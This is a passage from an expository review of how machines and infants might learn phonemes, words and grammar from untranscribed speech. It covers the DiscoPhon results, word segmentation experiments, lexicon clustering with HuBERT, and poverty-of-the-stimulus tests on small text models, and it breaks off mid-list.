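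*DiscoPhon* (Poli and colleagues, March 2026) gives each system ten hours of untranscribed read speech in a new language. Researchers can adjust their methods on six development languages (German, Swahili, Tamil, Thai, Turkish and Ukrainian) and then test them on six others (Basque, English, French, Japanese, Mandarin Chinese and Wolof). Systems may train beforehand only on languages other than these twelve, which excludes every model trained on English.

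In the many-to-one track, the system has 256 units, and the evaluators match each unit with the phoneme it most often coincides with in the transcription. Several units can share a phoneme, so a system isn't penalized in English for having separate units for the aspirated p and the plain p instead of grouping them itself. The number of units has to be fixed, because a system with a separate unit for every frame would get a perfect score.

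In the one-to-one track, the organisers give the system the number of phonemes in the language. It must produce that many units plus one for silence, and the evaluators find the best pairing of units with phonemes. The system therefore has to group allophones itself, and should find two p's in Thai but one in English.

Poli and colleagues tested HuBERT and SpidR, each trained on one of two speech collections. One has 6,000 hours divided evenly among about 20 languages, and the other has 8,000 hours spread over 3,966 languages, half of them with under ten minutes each. They tested every model before and after further training on the ten hours. The table gives average phone error rates on the six test languages, in percent.

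| Model and earlier training | Many-to-one, before | Many-to-one, after 10 hours | One-to-one, before | One-to-one, after 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, about 20 languages | 127.0 | 98.0 | 196.6 | 178.7 |
| HuBERT, 3,966 languages | 126.5 | 113.6 | 264.8 | 192.0 |
| SpidR, about 20 languages | 64.5 | 61.7 | 120.0 | 136.6 |
| SpidR, 3,966 languages | 84.8 | 65.4 | 142.1 | 133.5 |

Many-to-one results ranged from 61.7 percent for the best system to 127.0 percent for the worst. One-to-one results ranged from 120.0 to 264.8 percent, so every system scored worse than one that output nothing. The best one-to-one result came from a model that had not used the ten hours. Further training worsened that model's one-to-one result but improved its ABX error rate from 6.6 to 5.1 percent.

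Results also varied by language. The model with the best many-to-one average had an error rate of 41 percent in Basque and 96 percent in Mandarin. One possible reason is that the benchmark lists five simple vowels for Basque and eleven for Mandarin. Inventory size can't be the whole explanation, because the benchmark lists 42 phonemes for both Japanese and Mandarin, yet results were better for Japanese. Poli and colleagues also warn about the transcriptions, which software produced from standard pronunciations. The transcriptions leave out tones, the pitch patterns that distinguish many Mandarin words.

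After the ten hours of training, insertions made up 69 percent of this model's errors, substitutions 28 percent and deletions 4 percent. With an error rate of about 62 percent, this implies roughly 43 insertions, 17 substitutions and 2 or 3 deletions for every 100 phonemes. The model therefore identifies about 80 of the 100 correctly but also outputs about 43 extra symbols. The training mostly reduced substitutions and barely affected insertions. Poli and colleagues suggest smoothing the model's output across neighbouring frames, which would remove stray symbols like the e in "had".

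Smoothing would not solve the allophone problem. For the one-to-one track, Poli and colleagues suggest starting with many units and merging them step by step. A merging program would still need some basis other than similarity for combining the two p's in English but keeping them apart in Thai.

### Does a learner need phonemes?

The *DiscoPhon* results leave little doubt that these systems have not found the phoneme inventories of the languages they processed. Some researchers think this matters less than it seems, because a learner may not need one, at least at first.

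The main evidence comes from a simulation of infants in *Early phonetic learning without phonetic categories* (Schatz, Feldman and colleagues, 2021). At six to eight months, American and Japanese infants are about equally good at telling "rock" from "lock". By ten to twelve months, before they have said a word, the American infants are better at it. The usual explanation was that infants had learned their language's sound categories, which separate r from l in English but not in Japanese.

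Schatz and colleagues trained a clustering program on between 9 and 20 hours of either English or Japanese. Its input was a description of the spectrum every 10 milliseconds, with no boundaries marked between sounds, and it set the number of clusters automatically. In an ABX test, the programs trained on Japanese were much worse at telling r from l than those trained on English, as Japanese infants are. One hour of speech was enough to produce the gap. Of 1,295 contrasts in the two languages, 82 percent were easier for a program trained on the language the contrast came from.

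But the clusters did not resemble phonemes. The programs had 10 to 20 times as many clusters as the language had phonemes, and a typical cluster stayed active for about a quarter of a phoneme's length. The program represented the middle sound of a word in about two different ways when one person said the word ten times, and in about three ways when ten different people said it. Schatz and colleagues conclude that infants' early tuning to their language does not show that they have learned its vowels and consonants. Their claim covers only the direction of the differences between infants, because they did not try to match the size.

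In *Do Infants Really Learn Phonetic Categories?*, Feldman, Goldwater and colleagues (2021) extend the argument by proposing that infants first learn a space in which some differences between sounds become larger and others smaller, and divide it into categories later. All four of them also worked on the simulation, so this is not independent support. Children's boundaries between categories continue to sharpen from about age three to seven, and in some cases beyond.

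Aspiration shows how easily a discontinuity in hearing can be mistaken for a category. One-month-old infants notice a change in the delay before vocal-fold vibration more readily when it crosses the English boundary. This is weak evidence that they know the category, because other animals show the same jump in sensitivity, and a meta-analysis did not find that it sharpens in English-learning infants during the first year.

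Some evidence supports the older view. Between four and eight months, French-learning infants shift on this same dimension toward the French categories. Infants who learn to turn their heads when a vowel changes also keep doing so with new voices, as if they already knew that the vowel matters and the voice does not. Feldman and colleagues reply that the infants could be learning this during the experiment, which rewards correct turns with moving toys. They do not claim to have refuted the older view, and say there is little evidence yet to decide between the two views.

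Work on speech models suggests that much of the organisation linguists attribute to phonemes can exist without discrete units. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces*, examined wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related model, all trained on English. Subtracting the internal state for d from the state for b and adding the state for t gives a result close to the state for p, as though the model had separate directions for where the mouth closes and whether the vocal folds vibrate. This also worked, less consistently, for words from 95 other languages.

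Choi and colleagues also found that the state for a single frame holds features of the previous and following phones, in directions that don't interfere with one another. So a frame in the p of "spill" can also encode that an s came before, which a learner would need to know to work out that the missing puff of air is predictable. This may help explain the surplus of units, since clustering these states will tend to split one phoneme into several units according to its neighbours.

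Poli, Luthra and colleagues trained language models on English speech using 50, 100, 200 or 500 distinct SpidR units, and the best number depended on the test. The model with 50 units, the number closest to the 39 English phonemes in *DiscoPhon*, preferred a real word to an invented one such as "blick" 78 percent of the time, compared with about 82 percent for the models with more units. But it was the best at preferring grammatical sentences (61 percent, against 57 to 59 percent for the others). Neither result suggests that the units must match the phonemes exactly before learning can begin.

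Splitting the English p into two units does little harm, because "pill" always gets the aspirated unit and "spill" the plain one, so each word keeps a stable form. Merging the two p's in Thai would do more harm, because the words for "forest" and "to split" would become the same string. The learner would have to tell them apart from the surrounding words, as English speakers do with the two meanings of "bit". Large sets of units reduce the risk of merging, but they are prone to stray insertions, which can give one word a different string of units each time somebody says it.

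## Finding words in continuous speech

To find the words of a language, a learner has to cut the stream of speech into pieces and notice when two pieces are the same word. It must do this without being told what a word is, and linguists haven't agreed on a definition of "word".

### What counts as a word

*The indeterminacy of word segmentation and the nature of morphology and syntax* (Haspelmath, 2011) shows that defining a word as whatever stands between two spaces, as English readers can, works poorly for other languages. Chinese, Japanese and Sanskrit are written without spaces between words, as was most European writing until about a thousand years ago. The linguists and missionaries who first wrote down the Bantu languages of Africa disagreed about whether the elements before a verb are part of it or separate words. Asking speakers doesn't settle such questions. When John Peterson gave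 12 sentences to six speakers of Kharia, an Indian language, who could also read Hindi, they disagreed about the number of words in every sentence, and their counts for one sentence ranged from one to four.

Haspelmath examined ten grammatical tests and found that no test or combination of tests picks out the units people write as words. One test defines a word as the smallest thing a person can say alone. By that test, "to Lagos" is one word, because "to" can't stand alone, while "firewater" is a phrase, because "fire" and "water" both can. Another test uses the places where a speaker could pause, but speakers of Dalabon, an Australian language, can pause inside the single long word that means "he will get firewood".

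In 2023 Haspelmath proposed a definition of "word", which is reproduced in Grammaticon's online glossary entry *Concept: word*. It covers the smallest forms that can stand alone, small dependent forms such as "the", and roots or compounds together with any endings they need. A learner that has only recordings couldn't apply this definition, because Haspelmath defines a root as a form that denotes an object, an action or a property, and the learner doesn't know what any form denotes. The definition hasn't ended the dispute among linguists either. Cecchini (2025), in *Quid verbumst?*, notes that those who annotate collections of sentences still follow different standards.

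In *wordhood*, a message to a linguistics mailing list, Dryer (2017) points out that this debate concerns grammatical tests, whereas authors who describe languages mostly decide what to write as a word by its sound. Criteria based on sound are more useful to a learner with only recordings, though they can also conflict. In Turkish, for example, stress and vowel harmony (the matching of vowels within a stretch of speech) pick out different stretches.

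For this learner, a workable definition of a word is a stretch of speech that recurs in many contexts and sounds roughly the same each time. Researchers score such learners using a cruder definition. They use software to align a written transcript with the audio, and they count whatever appears between spaces in the transcript as a word. A learner that stored "New York" as one unit would lose points, although nothing in the sound rules that out.

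### Dips in predictability

Syllables inside a word predict one another better than syllables on either side of a word boundary. The usual measure is the *transition probability*:

P(Y | X) = number of times Y follows X ÷ number of times X occurs

In "pretty baby", "ty" follows "pre" more reliably than "ba" follows "ty", because many different words can come after "pretty".

*Statistical learning by 8-month-old infants* (Saffran, Aslin and Newport, 1996) tested whether infants can find words using transition probabilities, the chances that one syllable follows another. A speech synthesiser said four invented words ("tupiro", "golabu", "bidaku" and "padoti") in random order for two minutes, in a monotone with no pauses or stress. Each word occurred 45 times and never twice in a row. Each of the 12 syllables belonged to only one word, so the transition probability between syllables within a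 word was 1.0. Any of the three other words could follow a word, each with a probability of 0.33.

Twenty-four infants heard the stream. Afterwards, a loudspeaker repeated one three-syllable string at a time for as long as the infant looked at a blinking light beside the speaker. On average, the infants listened for 7.97 seconds to words from the stream and 8.85 seconds to strings of the same syllables in orders they had never heard. Infants who know something well often attend longer to what is new, so the difference suggests that they recognised the words.

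Another 24 infants took a harder test, which compared a new set of words with "part-words" that join the end of one word to the start of the next. An infant who had heard "daropi" followed by "golatu" had also heard "pigola", but "go" followed "pi" with a probability of only 0.33. The infants listened to words for 6.77 seconds and to part-words for 7.60, a statistically reliable difference. Half the infants heard a language in which the words and part-words changed places, so a preference for particular syllables can't explain the difference.

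Part-words were also rarer than words in the stream, so the infants could have been counting how often whole strings occurred. *Computation of Conditional Probability Statistics by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1998) controlled for this by making the words and part-words in the test equally common, and infants still told them apart. The ability is not limited to language or to humans. Kirkham and colleagues (2002) cite findings that infants also track sequences of tones this way and that cotton-top tamarins, a kind of monkey, learned from the same syllables.

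Real speech is harder to segment than the synthetic stream. The audiobook transcripts that Kamper used contain 13.0 million syllables and 9.4 million words, or 1.39 syllables per word, so at least 61 percent of the words must have a single syllable. These words contain no transitions between syllables. A learner that marks a boundary wherever the transition probability is lower than on either side can never mark both edges of such a word, because two neighbouring probabilities can't each be lower than the other. It could instead mark a boundary wherever the probability is below a fixed level, but it would have to find the right level.

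### Storing words to save space

A learner can also look for the set of words that gives the shortest description of the whole recording. Storing a stretch of sound once in a lexicon and then referring to it saves space if the stretch recurs often enough. Michael Brent and Timothy Cartwright applied this idea to word segmentation in 1996, and Sharon Goldwater, Thomas Griffiths and Mark Johnson gave it a probabilistic form in 2009.

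The two-minute stream of "bidaku" and its companions can serve as an example. The learner first writes a lexicon, spelling each entry as its syllables followed by an end mark. That makes 13 possible symbols, each costing log₂ 13, or about 3.7 bits, so "bidaku" costs 4 × 3.7 = 14.8 bits. The learner then writes the stream as a list of entries. With four equally common entries, each use costs log₂ 4 = 2 bits, and the 180 words cost 360 bits. Other ways of cutting the same stream cost more:

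| Units in the lexicon | Entries | Bits for lexicon | Bits for stream | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single syllables | 12 | 89 | 1,936 | 2,025 |
| The four words | 4 | 59 | 360 | 419 |
| Pieces cut one syllable late, such as "dakupa" | 12 | 178 | 645 | 823 |
| Pairs of words | 12 | 311 | 323 | 634 |
| The whole stream as one entry | 1 | 2,002 | 0 | 2,002 |

Smaller units shorten the lexicon but lengthen the encoded stream, and larger units do the opposite. The four words give the shortest total. Cutting the stream one syllable late produces pieces like the part-words in the infant experiment. Using these pieces makes the total about twice as long as using the words, because there are three times as many different pieces.

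The method can go wrong with more data. Encoding the stream as pairs of words takes slightly less space than encoding it as single words, because no word follows itself and so only 12 of the 16 possible pairs occur. This saving grows with the length of the stream, while the larger lexicon that pairs require adds only a fixed amount. After about 1,200 words, or 13 and a half minutes, the lexicon and encoded stream together are shorter with pairs, and the learner would store "bidakupadoti" as a single entry.

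The mistake comes from treating each entry as independent of the one before. Goldwater, Griffiths and Johnson found it in transcripts of speech to children, where a learner that made this assumption tended to store common pairs such as "what's that" as single words. A learner that took the preceding word into account did better. In the example, a learner that takes into account that no word follows itself has only three choices each time, which take 1.58 bits per word. Storing pairs would then take the same number of bits per word, so the shorter lexicon of four words is again the better choice.

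### From symbols to sound

Both methods depend on recognising that two syllables are the same. This is trivial with a transcript, but two recordings of "bidaku" are never identical. Suppose a program gives a syllable its usual label 80 percent of the time. All three syllables of "bidaku" then get their usual labels in about 51 percent of recordings (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and the other recordings look like different words. These errors make transition probabilities within words harder to distinguish from those across word boundaries, and a lexicon entry that doesn't match the recordings doesn't help compress them.

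Dunbar, Cao and colleagues (2017), in *The Zero Resource Speech Challenge 2017*, measured how much worse systems find words in sound than in transcripts. They scored systems from 0 to 100 percent by *token F1*, which combines the share of a system's pieces that match real words at both edges with the share of real words that it found. A program of the kind that Goldwater and colleagues developed, working on transcripts, scored 52 on average for English, French and Mandarin, 51 for German and 60 for Wolof. The best system working on sound scored 7, 12 and 5 respectively.

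Self-supervised models have since improved the results. *Should Top-Down Clustering Affect Boundaries in Unsupervised Word Discovery?* (Malan, van Niekerk and Kamper, 2025) compares two systems based on HuBERT. The simpler one measures how much the model's internal state changes from each frame to the next and puts a word boundary at each peak, because states within a word tend to be similar. It then averages the states in each piece and clusters the averages to form a lexicon.

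The other system starts with more boundaries than it needs and uses the lexicon to choose among them. It scores each piece by its length and its distance from the nearest cluster, keeps the boundaries that give each utterance the lowest total score, and then recalculates the clusters. It repeats this five times. As in the shortest-description method, a piece scores low if it resembles something the system has already stored. The table gives token F1 in percent.

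| Language | Boundaries first, then clusters | Clusters help choose boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| English | 24.0 | 14.7 |
| French | 17.2 | 20.0 |
| Mandarin | 22.7 | 25.1 |
| German | 10.9 | 9.7 |
| Wolof | 19.5 | 24.5 |

Neither system is clearly better, and the one that revises its boundaries took four to five times as long on most languages. The strongest sound-based system of 2017 scored between 6 and 19 on the same measure, and its German score of 11.5 was still higher than those of both newer systems.

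The simpler system once cut the end of a phrase into "them-be" and "fore" and grouped "them-be" with other recordings of "be". A system that can move its boundaries might repair this. To test how well the lexicon chooses boundaries, Malan and colleagues gave the revising system every true word boundary mixed with wrong ones that HuBERT suggested. Revision raised the share of correct boundaries from 56 to 62 percent, but it also discarded about one in seven of the true ones. The lexicon therefore gives only weak guidance about where words begin and end.

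### With the boundaries supplied

Researchers can test how well a system groups words, separately from how well it finds them, by giving it the true word boundaries. Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2025, *Unsupervised Lexicon Learning from Speech Is Limited by Representations Rather Than Clustering*) did this with 5.4 hours of English from 40 speakers. They also gave the systems the true number of different words, 8,006. The best system reached a *purity* of 89.6 percent, meaning that about one in ten word recordings was in a cluster where another word was the most common.

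To find out what caused the remaining errors, Slabbert and colleagues put all recordings of each word into one cluster and ran two clustering programs from that starting point. Purity fell from 100 percent to 81.5 with one program and 83.6 with the other, because many recordings were closer to another word's cluster than to their own. They then gave all recordings of a word nearly identical representations, and both programs produced a perfect lexicon. Almost any program would succeed at that, so the first test is more informative. It shows that the model's states vary too much between recordings of the same word.

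Experience with the language reduces this variation. States from a model trained only on English gave a purity of 64.3 percent on Mandarin, while states from a model trained on 10,000 hours of Mandarin gave 82.8 percent. A learner with only recordings could get this much experience, since a single radio station broadcasts 10,000 hours in about 14 months.

Two 2026 papers from the same laboratory suggest that the verdict against representations is too simple. In *Revisiting Lexicon Evaluation in Unsupervised Word Discovery*, Malan, Slabbert and Kamper (2026) criticise the usual score, normalised edit distance, which compares the phonemes of every pair of pieces within a cluster. For example, "cat" and "cats" differ by one sound in four, or 25 percent. A cluster of ten pieces has 45 pairs and a cluster of four has 6, so the larger cluster counts 7.5 times as much although it is only 2.5 times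 as big. The score also ignores whether a word is split across clusters, so a system with five clusters for "the" is not penalised as long as each is pure.

Malan and colleagues proposed weighting clusters by size and adding a score for how consistently recordings of the same word end up in the same cluster. They kept the older practice of judging each piece of speech by the phonemes it contains. Matching each piece to the written word it overlaps most would hide some mistakes, such as the misplaced s when a system cuts "the cats eat" into "the", "cat" and "seat".

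Slabbert, Malan and Kamper (2026) used the new scores to compare clustering programs in *Recovering the Zipfian Distribution in Unsupervised Term Discovery*. In any language a few words are very common and most are rare. Of the 84,163 different words in Kamper's audiobooks, a third occur only once. The most widely used program, K-means, tends to make clusters of similar size, so it splits common words into many clusters. An alternative links any two recordings that are similar enough, then divides the resulting network into groups that can be any size.

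Given true word boundaries and the same representations, K-means scored 88 out of 100 for keeping different words apart but only 26 for keeping recordings of the same word together, while the network method scored 90 and 54. The choice of clustering program therefore matters a great deal, and the 2025 study was right mainly in showing that no program can fully correct the flaws in the states. When the system had to find its own syllable-sized pieces, the combined score was 20 for K-means and 37 for the network method.

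### Reading a word and discovering one

These poor lexicons seem hard to reconcile with the results of probing the same kind of model. In *Do speech foundation models really learn words?*, Huo and Dunbar (2026) trained a simple classifier to identify which of 8,217 English words a 20-millisecond frame belongs to. It was over 90 percent accurate on the ninth and tenth layers of HuBERT and the seventh and eighth layers of wav2vec 2.0, each of which has 12 layers.

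A model that encoded only phonemes might also pass this test, since a word's sounds usually identify it. Huo and Dunbar therefore subtracted the average state for each phoneme, then did the same for sequences of two and three phonemes. Subtracting the averages for three-phoneme sequences lowered accuracy for words of three to six phonemes, but in the best layers it stayed well above the 50 percent expected from guessing the most common word for each sequence. These layers therefore encode which word is being spoken, beyond the few sounds nearest the frame. HuBERT's training didn't require this, because a hidden stretch can be as short as 200 milliseconds, or about three phonemes, so short sequences of sounds could have been enough.

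Huo and Dunbar then used an unsupervised system to find the words. It took features from HuBERT's ninth layer, marked boundaries where the change in those features peaked, and sorted the pieces into 13,967 clusters. Its token F1 was between 0.16 and 0.18, depending on the settings.

Both results can hold because the classifier was trained on many frames labeled with their correct words, so it learned which aspects of the state to use. A clustering program has no labels and compares whole states. Suppose a state consisted of two numbers, one that differs by 1 between "staircase" and "groaned", and one that differs by 5 between careful and hurried speech. A classifier would learn to ignore the second number and would make no mistakes. But a hurried "groaned" would be closer to a hurried "staircase" (a distance of 1) than to a careful "groaned" (a distance of 5), so a clustering program would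 group the recordings by speaking style. Huo and Dunbar describe this kind of information as "drowned out" by irrelevant dimensions.

Their data support the explanation. When they subtracted each phoneme's average state before clustering, the pieces within each cluster became more alike, and token F1 rose slightly, from 0.162 to 0.169 in one setting. A learner with only recordings couldn't do this, because the subtraction requires phoneme labels, but the result shows that the clustering program was missing word information that was already there.

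Discovery is also a harder task because the system must place both edges of a word to within 20 milliseconds, while the classifier doesn't have to find where a word starts. On the same 5.4 hours of English, the simpler system that Malan and colleagues tested in 2025 found about 42 percent of the true boundaries, and about 42 percent of the boundaries it proposed were true. If success at the two edges of a word were unrelated, both would be right about 18 percent of the time (0.42 × 0.42). The measured token F1, which scores complete words, was 16 percent.

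The probe result, like a good ABX score, shows only that the states contain the information. A learner that has only recordings would have to work out which differences between states matter for words, and no method tested so far does this well.

### Does a learner need word-sized units?

Kamper's small neural networks predicted speech most efficiently when the units were words, though a perfect model would do equally well with any unit. Using words saves capacity because once the model has predicted "staircase", it doesn't have to predict each phone in the word.

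Longer units save even more of this work, but each is rarer, so the model has fewer examples for estimating how often it occurs and what follows it. Kamper joined words that often occur together into single units, up to "on the other side of the". Adding 5,000 such units raised the rate from 28.07 to 29.27 bits per second, nearly as high as the 29.56 for phones. Adding the 200 most common combinations slightly helped a simpler model that used only the previous two units as context, because longer units gave it more context. The pairs in the "bidaku" example take fewer bits for the same reason, since that learner used no context.

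A model's capacity can matter more than the choice of unit. On the written text of the audiobooks, the best small model needed 27.48 bits per second, while a language model with 3 billion parameters, trained on trillions of words and word fragments, needed 25.26. This gain of 2.2 bits per second is larger than the gap of 1.5 between words and phones in the small networks. There is therefore less reason to cut speech into words before prediction when the learner has a lot of capacity and data.

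A learner working from sound would also lack Kamper's transcripts, and at a token F1 of 0.17, most of its units would be fragments of words or pieces of two words joined together. Nobody has shown that such units would still be more efficient than phones.

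## Finding grammar in speech

A learner that has found the words of a language still has to work out how they combine. Words belong to classes such as nouns and verbs, form phrases, and can be connected to other words far away in the sentence. In "the baby on the staircase slept", "on the staircase" is a phrase inside a longer phrase, and "slept" goes with "baby", although "staircase" comes right before it. The recordings contain the order of the words, along with some melody and pauses, but the learner has to infer the classes, phrases and connections.

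### Word classes

Words of the same class tend to have the same neighbours, so a learner can find classes by counting each word's neighbours. Suppose the archive contains only eight sentences: "the baby slept", "a baby groaned", "the dog slept", "a dog groaned", "the dog bit a baby", "a baby bit the dog", "the bit fell" and "a bit fell". The table shows how often five of the words occur in each of three contexts.

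| Word | Right after "the" or "a" | Right after "baby" or "dog" | Right before "the" or "a" |
|---|---|---|---|
| baby | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| dog | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| slept | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| groaned | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| bit | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Baby" and "dog" have identical rows, and so do "slept" and "groaned". Cosine similarity, a common measure, is 1 for rows in the same proportions, such as "baby" and "dog", and 0 for rows that share no context, such as "baby" and "slept". "Bit" scores 0.58 with both groups because it is a noun in two sentences and a verb in two others. A learner that gave each word a single class would get some uses of "bit" wrong, so it would do better to classify each occurrence by its neighbours.

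The columns treat "the" and "a" as one context, and "baby" and "dog" as another. The learner could discover these pairings from the same eight sentences, since "baby", "dog" and "bit" all follow both "the" and "a", and both "baby" and "dog" come before "slept", "groaned" and "bit". The groups would have no names, but the learner doesn't need the terms "noun" and "verb" to use them.

Real recordings would give messier counts. The most useful neighbours are very common words such as "the", which K-means tends to split into many clusters. If it split "the" into five clusters, the learner would have to discover that all five behave alike before using them as one context.

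### Two rules for the same question

English speakers form many yes/no questions by moving an auxiliary (a helping verb such as "can" or "will") to the front. "The dog can swim" becomes "Can the dog swim?" This example fits both a *linear* rule, which moves the first auxiliary in the sentence, and a *hierarchical* rule, which moves the auxiliary of the main clause wherever it is. The two rules give the same result for every sentence with only one clause and one auxiliary.

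The linear and hierarchical rules turn "the dog that can swim will bark" into different questions. The linear rule produces "Can the dog that swim will bark?" and the hierarchical rule produces "Will the dog that can swim bark?", which is the correct one. To apply the hierarchical rule, a learner must know that "that can swim" is a clause inside the phrase about the dog. The linear rule requires only scanning from the start of the sentence, so a learner that preferred simple rules and considered questions on their own would probably choose the linear rule.

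### The poverty of the stimulus

Chomsky argued from cases like this that children are born with biases specific to language, because the speech they hear is too little or too ambiguous to determine the grammar they acquire. This is called the argument from the *poverty of the stimulus*. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) sets out its premises, and the disputes about each are largely separate.

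The argument's first premise is that several rules fit what children hear. Few people dispute this, because every short question fits both the linear and the hierarchical rule.

The argument also requires that children hear too few of the sentences that would rule out the wrong rules. Geoffrey Pullum and Barbara Scholz objected in 2002 that linguists had mostly asserted this without counting, and they found such sentences in ordinary texts. Julie Legate and Charles Yang replied the same year that fewer than one in a thousand sentences spoken to children rule out the wrong rule for yes/no questions. Yang, Bisazza and colleagues measured a rate of 0.22 percent in a mixture of transcribed speech and simple written texts. If a child hears 4.28 million sentences, an estimate Johnson cites, that would include at most about 4,300 such sentences at the first rate and about 9,400 at the second. The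 evidence is rare but present, so whether it is enough depends on how many examples a learner needs.

The next premise is that children reliably arrive at the right rule anyway. They do learn it, but they make many mistakes on the way. Stephen Crain and Mineharu Nakayama tested the premise in 1987 by getting children to ask questions with two auxiliaries. According to figures that Yang and colleagues collected, children aged three years two months to four years seven months got 38 percent right, and older children, up to almost six, got 80 percent.

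Finally, the argument requires that no general-purpose learning method could reach the right rule from the same speech. Amy Perfors, Joshua Tenenbaum and Terry Regier challenged this in 2011. They pointed out that a child chooses a grammar for the whole language, and that allowing phrases inside phrases may simplify the rest of the grammar enough to justify the added complexity. Their program weighed each candidate grammar's simplicity against its fit to transcripts of speech to a child, and it preferred a hierarchical grammar. But they had supplied the candidate grammars and replaced every word with its class, so the program started with much of what a learner working from sound would need to find. Yang and colleagues group this result with early statistical models whose success was only superficial.

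Chomsky's case is stronger where children hear no direct evidence. English speakers can say "Who do you wanna kiss?", but they can't say "Who do you wanna laugh?" to ask which person should laugh. By about age four, children judge such sentences as adults do, although nobody tells them that the second is wrong. This is the difficulty behind Gold's theorem. A learner that uses probabilities can get around it only if it has heard enough similar sentences to notice that the wrong ones are missing.

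### Training text models on a child's share of words

Researchers can use text models to test the premise about general-purpose learning. Yang and colleagues took collections of 10, 30 and 50 million words, a range that covers most estimates of what a child hears by the age of five. About three quarters of the material was transcribed speech. They deleted every sentence that directly supported the correct rules, then trained transformers, the type of neural network behind chatbots, on the rest. They tested the models on pairs of sentences and counted an answer as correct if the grammatical sentence was more predictable to the model, so guessing would score 50 percent.

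The tests cover yes/no questions, "wanna", reflexives and *islands*. An example of a reflexive is "the boy said the girl likes herself", where "himself" would be wrong. Islands are phrases that a question word cannot be moved out of, so "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" is English, but "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" is not. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last column is for GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with the same design, trained on 40 gigabytes of text.

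| Construction | 10 million words | 50 million words | 100 million words | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 81.5 | 95.1 |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 51.9 | 78.7 |
| Reflexives | 52.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 | 77.5 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 92.1 | 43.6 |

The models trained on the two smaller corpora learned something about islands and reflexives without direct evidence, which only the corpus of 100 million words contained. GPT-2 probably did badly on "wanna" because it had trained mainly on written text, where the word is rare.

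Yang and colleagues stress that all four scores at 10 million words are statistically above chance, but the results for yes/no questions are weak evidence of a hierarchical rule. Accuracy fell slightly as the training data grew. Without direct evidence, a simpler model that only tracks sequences of up to five words scored between 57 and 61 percent on the same questions, higher than the transformers. It cannot represent clauses, so a score of 55 percent can come from local word patterns. Restoring the deleted sentences at their natural rate barely changed the transformers' score at 50 million words, which was 54.1 percent with them and 53.8 percent without.

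On reflexives, children's average score in experiments rises from 57.5 percent shortly after age four to 89.4 percent at six. The transformers reached only 73 percent after training on more words than most six-year-olds have heard. The scores are not strictly comparable, because the children acted out sentences or answered questions while the models compared probabilities.

Yang and colleagues also tried three ways to help the models. Some models first trained on nested brackets, which have a hierarchical structure but no words. Others began with a strong preference for nearby words that gradually weakened, to imitate a child's growing memory. A third group received a grammatical analysis of each sentence during training. These analyses helped the most on general tests of grammar, and they helped with reflexives and yes/no questions but not with islands. A learner with only recordings wouldn't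 have them.

The BabyLM challenge is a yearly competition to train good models on at most 10 or 100 million words. Its main test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best model answered 81 percent correctly after 10 million words and 86 percent after 100 million. Individual people score close to 90 percent. The gap is fairly small, but most of these models go through their training data several times, some up to ten, while a child hears each sentence once. The best model also trained mostly on text that no toddler would hear, and only about 10 percent of its data was speech to children.

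Another test measures whether models favour surface rules, such as "does 'the' come before 'a'?", or grammatical ones, such as "is the main verb in the '-ing' form?" Most entries in the first BabyLM challenge favoured the surface rules. Bazin and colleagues conclude that child-scale models have neither refuted the argument from the poverty of the stimulus nor shown a need for innate grammar. This seems right for yes/no questions, but for islands, the models' success without direct evidence weakens the claim that children need an innate constraint.

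*Once a Tree, Always a Tree?* (Yamaguchi, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) lists three things that researchers have found push a model toward hierarchical rules, namely more direct evidence, deeper nesting of clauses in the training data, and training that continues long after the model has fitted its data. The paper's own experiment tested whether the preference for hierarchical rules carries over from one language to another, using sentences like "Dogs on the donkey play the cello", in which a linear rule would make the verb agree with "donkey".

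The models trained in two stages, on about 50 million word pieces each time, and the second stage was always English without sentences of this kind. When the first stage was also English without them, the models chose the right verb 56.0 percent of the time. Including them in the first stage raised this to 61.5 percent. The gain was 1.7 points when the first language was German and 0.5 when it was Japanese. The transfer failed when both stages were English but every word piece had a different code number in the second. These models had apparently tied the rule to particular words rather than learning a general idea of phrases that they could apply to a new vocabulary.

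A learner that has only recordings can still use far more words than a child hears. The model trained on 100 million words scored 52 percent on yes/no questions and GPT-2 scored 79 percent, which suggests that quantity matters a great deal. OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.4 scored over 90 percent on every construction in the test. GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text contain roughly 7 billion words. At the speed of Kamper's audiobooks, one radio station would need about 80 years to broadcast that many, and ten stations would need about eight. Even a strong version of Chomsky's argument about children might therefore not apply to an alien with a large archive, if the alien could turn the sound into something as clean as text.

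### Sentence structure in models of sound

Speech models have to find words and grammar together. In *Layer-wise Minimal Pair Probing Reveals Contextual Grammatical-Conceptual Hierarchy in Speech Representations*, He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how much grammar these models pick up. They used a speech synthesiser to turn 116,300 pairs of written sentences, mostly from BLiMP, into audio. For each sentence, they averaged a model's internal states over time and trained a simple classifier to tell acceptable sentences from unacceptable ones. With wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and a related model, none of them trained on text, the classifiers were more than 90 percent accurate on sentence structure and 80 to 90 percent on word forms.

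The score above 90 percent is less impressive than it looks. One pair contrasts "Mark figured out that most governments appreciate Steve" with "Mark figured out who most governments appreciate Steve", and a classifier trained on many such pairs could succeed by detecting the word "who". The pairs that test word forms may be better evidence, although their scores are lower. In "The hospitals appreciates Claire", neither "hospitals" nor "appreciates" is wrong on its own, so a classifier has to detect the mismatch between them, unless plural subjects happen to be more common among the wrong sentences.

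de Heer Kloots, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech*, looked at when grammar appears during training. They trained six models on 831 hours of Dutch conversations, interviews, news and read speech. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models. Two were HuBERT models that predicted clusters of raw sound, and two were HuBERT models that predicted clusters made from the states of the first HuBERT pair. At regular points during training, the researchers measured nine levels of structure in the models' internal states:

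1. the acoustics of the sound
2. phones
3. types of syllable, such as consonant plus vowel
4. particular syllables
5. particular words
6. differences between words that sound the same
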